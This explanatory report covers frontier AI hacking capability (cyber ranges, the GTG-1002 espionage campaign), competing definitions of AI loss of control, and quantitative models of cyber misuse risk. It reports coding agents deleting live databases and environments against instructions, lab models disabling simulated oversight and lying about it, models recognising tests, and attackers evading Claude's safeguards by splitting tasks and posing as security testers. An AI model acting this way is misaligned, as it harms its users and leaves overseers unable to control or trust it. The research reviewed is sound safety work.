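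Correlations across many models might settle how closely coding and hacking skills are related. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. (Its description of the method swaps the two figures, but the gap is small either way.) So a model that ranks high in one field usually ranks high in the others.

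That is weaker support for step 2 than it sounds, because models released years apart differ on almost every task. Newer ones will score higher at both coding and hacking even if neither skill helps the other. The medians also don't include a figure for coding and hacking specifically. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* now provides separate scores for software engineering and cybersecurity, which would allow a direct comparison, ideally among models of similar age.

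The tools of code generation carry over to hacking more clearly than the skills do. A coding agent can inspect files, write code, run commands, read the results and try again. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) points out that these actions overlap strongly with those needed to break into websites, although nobody designed the agents for that. Anthropic searched for zero-days using Claude Code, its ordinary coding product, and a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw in the program. A coding agent with a command line and network access has many of the tools an attacker would want.

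### The case against the Mythos claims

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. At the time of the announcement, outsiders could check very little, because maintainers had repaired less than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was withholding the details. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence two months later.

One objection was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed its release. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about the model's skill, since harm also depends on safeguards and attackers. Epoch AI found that some of the score comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum. Its own index of about 15 benchmarks, mostly about exploits, put the released version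 of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The critics have a better case on finding flaws. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If those models saw only the faulty passage of code, their task was much easier than searching a whole operating system, where most of the work is knowing where to look. But a defender could run a cheap model over every passage in turn, as long as it didn't raise too many false alarms.

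Curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, was a fairer test. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they got access to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

Elsewhere, the number of serious flaws recorded across 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits, so organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

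Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits and perhaps a smaller one in finding flaws, where its main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. This fits the earlier pattern, in which models first became good at finding flaws, the part of hacking most like debugging. Their skill at developing exploits came later and more suddenly.

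### Attacking a whole network

To test how well AI models can chain attack steps together, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range, or simulated network, called "The Last Ones". It represents a company's network. An attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. The two models were much closer on AISI's easier single-skill challenges, as the trade publication UC Today noted, which suggests that chaining steps together is partly a separate skill. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower",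 which simulates an industrial system. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Chance could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6, so it is more significant that a model had now finished both ranges.

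AISI also tracks progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too.

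These figures are uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both new models solve nearly all of them, so AISI can't tell how far the models' time horizons extend. For most tasks, AISI used experts' estimates of the time needed rather than timing anyone. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, at 50% reliability.

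AISI compares its own trend with a software engineering trend from METR, a research non-profit. METR's trend implies a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. The two trends have a similar pace, as one would expect if the same underlying gains improve both coding and hacking. But two skills can improve equally fast for separate reasons, so the similar pace doesn't show that improvement in one causes improvement in the other.

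In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on single-skill tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. That puts it four months behind the leading closed models on single skills and seven months behind on whole attacks. Here too, single-task results overstate how close a model is to carrying out a whole attack.

None of these results covers the last part of an attack, working against active defenders. No defenders monitor AISI's ranges, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The attacks also start from inside the network, with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access, but that it is unknown whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI planned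 to add monitoring and live responses to future ranges.

In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues distinguished between AI systems that assist with parts of an attack and systems that execute a whole attack. They described growing automation, including at least one real case in which people stepped in only for critical decisions, but knew of no reported attack that an AI system had carried out entirely alone. Mythos Preview's complete runs went beyond assistance, since nobody guided the model between steps, but they took place in a simulation that AISI had set up. The Hugging Face breach in summer 2026 involved the company's live systems. It shows that an AI model can break into a real target, but a single breach does not show how often such attacks would succeed.

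## What counts as loss of control

Branch B of the example argument ends with a system that people cannot stop. That outcome is usually called "loss of control", but lawmakers and researchers also use the term for much smaller events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit wiped an entire production database, the live data that a service runs on, despite explicit instructions not to change anything. Control of the agent was easy to regain, but whether anyone had lost it in the first place depends on the definition.

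### Five definitions and one deleted database

The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Because of the "or", losing one of these abilities is enough. The user could still shut the agent down but had failed to direct it, so on a literal reading the deletion counts. The word "reliably" widens the definition further, since a model that follows instructions nine times out of ten cannot be reliably directed.

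The rest of the Code's appendix narrows the definition again. The Commission classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. Losing one database does not have such an impact. Being hard to reverse is a "contributing" characteristic rather than an essential one, so an episode that people could undo within a month might still qualify if it did enough damage. Stix and colleagues argue for this narrower reading, which also fits the Commission's rule that developers should settle doubts by considering the probability and severity of harm.

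The broadest wording is in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a loss-of-control scenario. They include acting contrary to instructions, subverting shutdown mechanisms, and merely operating "beyond the scope intended" by designers or operators. The deletion clearly counts. Read literally, the bill also covers a railway's chatbot that writes a passenger a poem when its operator intended it only to give train times. Harm to humanity appears only in the last item, which covers a system that "otherwise" behaves unpredictably and harmfully. The most obvious reading is that the other six items don't require harm, though a lawyer might argue that "otherwise" makes it a condition of all seven.

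Bengio and colleagues define loss of control much more narrowly in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems must operate "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but very expensive would count. Under the new wording, they do. The deletion meets neither condition. But the definition doesn't mention damage, so a harmless program that nobody could ever remove from the internet would technically meet it. Bengio and colleagues say that the scenarios vary in severity and that they concentrate on the severe ones.

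The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities that scientists, AI developers and government institutes draw up together. Its 2025 edition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines loss of control as "advanced AI systems such as AGI" escaping human control with no clear path to regaining it. The new edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. It uses "control" to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. It also treats behaviour that undermines this control as an early warning of loss of control, so researchers can take such behaviour seriously without claiming that control is already lost. The deleted database would not meet the 2025 definition, and it is also a doubtful warning, since the agent ignored an instruction but did not resist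 correction.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a system that diverges from its authorised constraints so far that the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcomes. This more plausibly means that the operator has lost all three abilities, because almost every accident would count if failing to prevent the outcome were enough. Here the agent diverged and nobody prevented the deletion, so the verdict depends on whether someone could restore the data. The same deletion could therefore be a loss of control at a company without backups but not at one with them.

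| Definition | Severity | Permanence | Intent in the system | Level of intelligence | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Significant impact on the EU market | Not required | Not required, but a possible source of the risk | That of the most advanced models | No, though yes if the definition stands alone |
| Senate bill | Mentioned only in the last item | Not required | Not required, though one item concerns goals | None stated | Yes |
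| International AI Safety Report 2026 | None stated | Regaining control extremely costly or impossible | Not required | None stated | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 wording | None stated | No clear path to regaining control | Not required | Advanced, with AGI as an example | No |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Any unwanted outcome | Operator cannot undo the outcome | Not required | None stated | Depends on recovery |

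None of the five requires the system to want to escape. Stix and colleagues explicitly allow for "pure malfunctions", in which an ordinary fault, rather than misalignment, causes the loss of control. They think such faults could occur even if researchers solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

A yes-or-no definition has to treat a deleted database and the end of humanity either as the same thing or as unrelated. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead:

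- Deviation: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: an event that causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: an event of maximum severity that nobody can ever reverse, such as human extinction.

The degree of loss of control depends on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting any process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which does not require standing the fallen ones up again.

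Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out where the published scenarios lie. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system would cause an outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions: the Code's, the Senate bill's, and those in the 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. They found 40 such scenarios, but could estimate the economic damage, which they used as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, for only 12. About half the estimates came from existing research on similar disasters, and the rest were their own rough calculations.

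They then converted each estimate to a score from 0 to 100, where 0 stands for $1 of damage and 100 for $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, every tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would do about $30 billion of damage and scores about 71.

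Stix and colleagues class eight scenarios as bounded loss of control and four, all about human extinction, as strict. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The deleted database falls well below the threshold for loss of control. Stix and colleagues class it as a deviation and reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees.

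Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage may not be the ideal measure and that none of their boundaries is exact. A more serious problem is that they used the same estimate for both axes, because the scenarios seldom contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Every scenario therefore has the same score for severity and persistence, so all the points on the graph fall on a single line. The graph cannot represent a minor harm that is permanent or a major disaster that ends within an hour. Stix and colleagues argue that the two measures roughly agree for these 12 scenarios, because long-lasting harms such as blackouts and banking crises usually cost more. They also note that the economic damage from extinction is unusually easy to estimate, which may have inflated its share.

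They infer from the lack of concrete scenarios below the $1.4 billion line that "loss of control" doesn't cover today's mishaps. The lack of such scenarios is reasonable evidence of how researchers use the term, but weaker evidence of what a law should cover, because people who write about the future dangers of AI have little reason to describe minor ones.

### Active and passive loss of control

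All these examples involve a system doing something people don't want, which Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control. Passive loss of control can happen without any system disobeying anyone. It occurs when people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions of society, that they undermine their own control.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients to treat first. Loss of control is active if the system hides its errors from the staff and blocks attempts to switch it off. It is passive if the system works as intended and the staff can overrule it at any time, but after ten years nobody remembers how to set priorities without it. A working off switch would help in the active case but not in the passive one, because switching the system off would leave the hospital unable to prioritise patients.

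There is some evidence of the small habits that might add up to passive loss of control. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Neither result shows a society losing control, and Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative to infer effects on that scale from individual habits.

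The two forms can also combine. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They found that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give. If an agent then starts to misbehave, it meets much less resistance.

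Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their graph because it is so uncertain. Their three degrees therefore describe active loss much better than passive loss.

### A much wider meaning of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even long discussions of the subject rarely explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". By this definition, control is mainly about whether people get what they want, and only secondarily about whether a machine obeys them. The paper gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because they can't cook.

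They hold that being in control takes four things:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working control loop, in which they (or a system acting for them) sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over.
- They need enough power and flexibility to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

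Control can fail at any of these points, and an AI system can cause the failure without taking control itself. For example, a system that floods a hospital's staff with false alarms disrupts their ability to sense what is wrong, so they lose some control over their patients' care. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose varying degrees of control through AI far below superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at any cognitive work), and that this potential has existed for a long time.

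Chin and colleagues also define control as relative, so any claim about it has to specify who has control and at what level. The company with the deleted database lost control over the safekeeping of its data, at least for a while, but probably not over its business as a whole. Similarly, when the extortion gang uses an AI-written exploit to lock a hospital's records, the gang still controls its model, but the hospital has lost control by this definition because it can no longer treat its patients properly. The definition describes the hospital's position well, but under it, an ordinary case of misuse also counts as loss of control.

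The main objection to such a broad definition is that it no longer guides action. One policy specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that loss of control covers a "very wide spectrum". The term technically covers both a chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions and a superintelligent agent that seizes resources around the world, but the two call for entirely different responses. Stix and colleagues worry that if the term is used for minor mishaps, people will stop taking it seriously.

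The Senate bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. If any action beyond a system's intended scope counts as loss of control, these scenarios happen every day. The department would always rate them as certain, which would not help it decide what to prevent.

A very narrow definition has the opposite weakness. If control counts as lost only when nobody can regain it, the label applies too late to be useful. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that people may not notice when they lose control, and that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. The Institute for Security and Technology deals with this by separating the outcome from its warning signs. Its scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any warning signs, to level 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. Isolated incidents in real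 use, such as the deleted database, belong at level 2. The scale is rough, because the deletion also caused "measurable harm", which appears at level 4. But it gives a government a reason to investigate a small event without calling it a catastrophe.

### Capability, propensity and an enabling environment

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control in their severe sense: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. Experts disagree about how likely all three are to occur together. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

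Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities:

- acting autonomously on long plans
- deception
- inferring what people believe and intend
- situational awareness, such as recognising a test
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- replicating and adapting without help

The list of capabilities is incomplete, and experts don't agree on which combination would be enough for loss of control. Writing code is not on the list, although a system might well need code to evade oversight or replicate. The list includes hacking as a way to fend off people who try to regain control. An AI system would have to use several of these capabilities together, over a long period and in the real world, so an excellent score on one of them is little evidence that the system could escape control.

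A harmful propensity can come from a person who deliberately builds or instructs a system to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues consider misalignment the more common concern, and describe two ways it arises. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, even though they were not correct more often. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

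The environment determines what a system with such a propensity can do. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to create new computing resources for itself, whereas a customer-service chatbot has no opportunity to do so.

An accident in December 2025 shows the three conditions at a small scale. Bollinger and colleagues recount that a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was given a routine bug to fix. It chose to delete the live environment and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. This took only moderate skill, a tendency towards drastic shortcuts, and the power to delete a live system. Without that power, the agent would not have caused the outage. The accident falls far short of Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because service returned the same day or the next.

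### The February 2026 conclusion and later findings

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But models that behaved this way usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents also consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to surprises. Bengio and colleagues added that there was too little evidence to tell whether current capabilities and propensities would develop into a real danger.

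The point about longer tasks has become outdated fastest. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack on a whole company network, which required the kind of sustained, independent work that Bengio and colleagues had said was beyond the agents of the time. But nobody was trying to stop the model, so the result provides little evidence about whether it could have kept going while people tried to shut it down.

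Testing has also become less trustworthy. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues called control-undermining capabilities and behaviour "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". They cite Apollo Research's evaluation of Claude 4.6. Because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore weaker evidence about propensity than it would be for a model that can't recognise a test, though this doesn't show that Claude 4.6 was misaligned.

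For evidence from outside the laboratory, Bollinger and colleagues cite the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The observatory searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period. These figures show that people encounter such behaviour in real use, but they are a poor measure of how quickly it is spreading, because users choose what to share and the number of people using agents was also growing.

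According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, companies are giving agents more autonomy, and leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, even in safety evaluations. Staff may then struggle to check whether the oversight works. These changes make problems harder to notice early, even if the models' tendencies stay the same.

These findings weaken the February conclusion's account of what agents can do and how well people can test them. But they don't include a case in which people tried to regain control of an AI system and found it impossible or extremely costly. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world loss-of-control incident that they could use to check their detection methods.

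## From hacking ability to mass harm by human attackers

Branch A of the example argument starts with a model that can break into real systems and ends with people using it to cause mass harm. Suppose someone with worse aims than the extortion gang wanted to disable hospitals across a whole country. For the model's skill to lead to thousands of deaths, six things would have to be true:

1. An attacker has access to the model, wants to do harm on that scale, and has the money, people and time to try.
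2. The model helps with the step that was holding the attacker back.
3. The attack succeeds against systems that someone is defending.
4. It spreads to many systems at once.
5. The victims can't restore those systems, or manage without them, before people get hurt.
6. The harm is severe enough to count as a catastrophe.

Hacking skill mostly affects whether an attacker gets past an obstacle and whether the attack then succeeds. The trade publication Insurance Day makes a similar point about Claude Mythos Preview. It criticises people for conflating a model's capability, an actor's intent and operational success, and argues that such models most plausibly increase capability and may have a marginal effect on intent.

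### What was holding the attacker back

Access is probably the easiest condition to meet. Attackers can trick a hosted model or download an open one, and they may gain access to even a closely guarded model. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw* notes that reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview worried cyber insurers.

The intent to cause mass harm is rarer than the ability. A ransomware gang gains nothing from killing hospital patients, and a government that could cut off another country's electricity has to fear retaliation.

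How much a model helps an attacker depends on what was holding the attacker back. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts about gangs that use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some experts argued that the hardest part of entering this business isn't technical. Many gangs are "affiliates" that use another group's ransomware and share the profits. One group, LockBit, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Gangs also need a name that victims recognise, or victims won't take their threats seriously. A model that writes exploits doesn't provide the deposit or the name, though other experts thought newcomers could do without a partner by reusing old ransomware code.

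The experts also disagreed about how much more often existing gangs would attack. Finding flaws and writing exploits takes up most of a gang's time, so a good model could free it to attack many more companies. But more attacks bring more police attention, which some gangs might not want.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation in which an AI model did most of the technical work. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

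The attackers chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude scanned networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Human operators approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests.

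Claude helped the group mainly by saving labour. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and its own software mostly connected them to Claude. But Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything.

In Ars Technica that November, outside researchers questioned how much had changed. Some doubted that the attackers could get so much independent work out of a model that often frustrated other users. Others compared the model to older hacking toolkits, which save effort without making attacks much more severe. Critics also objected that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that would let others check its account.

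These are good reasons to treat the 80 to 90% figure as a company's estimate about its own product. Even if the true share was much lower, Anthropic's account would still show that real attackers got past a leading model's safeguards and used it to enter several valuable targets. The account is weaker evidence about who else could do this, because GTG-1002 was a well-resourced, professional group that might have managed the same with more staff. Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups may now be able to run such campaigns is a forecast. The harm in this case was stolen information, with no reported destruction or deaths.

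### A formula for expected damage

A single case can't show how much AI adds to the total damage from cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to estimate this with a quantitative risk model. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success causes:

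R = N × A × p × D

R is the expected damage per year, N the number of attackers, A the attempts per attacker per year, p the chance of success and D the damage per success.

Suppose five gangs each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is 5 × 20 × 0.10 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If an AI model lets each gang attack 40 companies a year and succeed 15% of the time, the expected damage rises to $30 million a year, even though each successful attack still causes $1 million of damage.

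Murray and colleagues built nine such models. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the best-equipped state agencies. The scenarios are:

- invoice fraud by an amateur who sends deceptive emails
- data theft with purchased passwords
- theft of passwords to sell to other criminals
- flooding a bank's or retailer's systems with traffic until they fail
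- ransomware against small and medium-sized companies
- ransomware against large companies
- sabotage of a regional electricity company
- sabotage of a much larger electricity company
- state espionage against a weapons manufacturer

They divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They included a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The attack's chance of success, p, is the product of the chances for each step, estimated assuming the previous step succeeded. Uplift can therefore raise p most at the steps where attackers are least likely to succeed. If a gang already gets stolen data out of the network 90% of the time, even perfect help with that step would increase p by only a ninth.

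They first estimated a baseline in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. For ransomware against smaller companies, they assumed about 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million a year.

The result looks more precise than it is. The estimate of 10 gangs starts with about 700 affiliates and assumes that 200 of these are ten-person groups of the right skill level. It also assumes that 40% of the groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both lock and steal data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software flaw. The plausible range was 1 to 40 gangs, so this input alone could change the result by a factor of 40.

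### How a benchmark score becomes a probability

No dataset shows how much better a gang does when its AI model scores higher on a test. Murray and colleagues therefore used expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgements into numbers. They chose two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each step of an attack, they asked the experts how likely the attacker would be to succeed with a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

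Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, because it required 50 estimates from each person.

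For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of human experts. The model answered as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

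Some benchmarks are only weakly related to the steps they are matched with. Neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so Murray and colleagues used Cybench for that step, reasoning that performance on its cryptography puzzles gives some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the files.

Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 runs. Each run picked one expert, randomly drew a value for every factor from that expert's estimates, and multiplied the values. The spread of the results shows how much the total could vary given the experts' uncertainty about their estimates.

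*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can base their estimates on decades of incident data, whereas experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never happened. These data help with estimates for common crimes such as ransomware, but not for a cyberattack that kills thousands, because they include no such attack. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that few people understand both AI development and the relevant area of risk. It also cites research in which language models gave informative starting estimates for risk models but were unreliable in some respects.

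### What the model found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. Amateur email fraud had the largest relative increase, partly because AI writes convincing personal messages. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four factors in the formula explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

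Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. That part of the fall results from how the language model answered, so it isn't evidence about attackers.

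The ranges are very wide. For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates produced these totals:

| AI available to attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that has mastered both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

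With the 2025 models, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. Murray and colleagues measure uplift by comparing averages, which a few very high values can raise, so there can be uplift even though the most likely value is close to the $102 million baseline. The human experts predicted much larger increases in this scenario, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the figures predate Mythos Preview.

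SaferAI's later article *Quantitative AI risk assessment* defends the attempt by comparing it with nuclear safety. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published a study that estimated the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the numbers, and the regulator partially rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident developed from events of that kind. This is a good reason to record assumptions where others can check them, but it doesn't justify trusting the first estimates.

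A commenter on the article argued that experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described an AI model to them and asked directly how much damage it would cause. They could then allow for effects that the formula leaves out, such as very profitable attacks attracting more attackers and defenders spending more once their losses grow. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. But it conceded that the formula treats its factors as independent, and that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation. It is now adding other evidence, such as results from cyber ranges.

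The critic replied to the point about narrow questions that if experts agree on all of them and still disagree about the total, the organisers' choice of formula is hiding the disagreement. The formula therefore seems more useful for showing which steps AI helps with than for predicting total damage.

### Why the formula can't settle branch A

The formula produces an average, which doesn't distinguish frequent, smaller losses from rare, extreme ones. In the invented example, the gangs caused $10 million of damage a year through ten attacks that cost $1 million each. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a single $10 billion attack also averages $10 million a year, but a government would want to prepare for it very differently. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to judge such rare, extreme losses and that a separate model for them would probably be more accurate.

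The formula also has trouble with attacks that nobody carries out today. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so multiplying them by any factor to account for AI still gives zero. Someone would have to guess the new numbers without a baseline, and these are the attacks that people worried about branch A have in mind.

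Even the most destructive of the nine scenarios falls well short of mass death. In it, a state disconnects about 30 substations of a large American electricity company and leaves roughly a million customers without power. The attacker wants to cause billions of dollars in losses but stay below the level that would bring certain retaliation. These losses are far smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Murray and colleagues count all harm in dollars for simplicity, so the model doesn't estimate deaths.

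### Costly disruption and mass death

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 gives some idea of what happens when a failure spreads. Attackers whom Western governments identified as Russian military hackers hid the destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall tens of thousands of computers, but did so in about ten days.

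In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines with a faulty update, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

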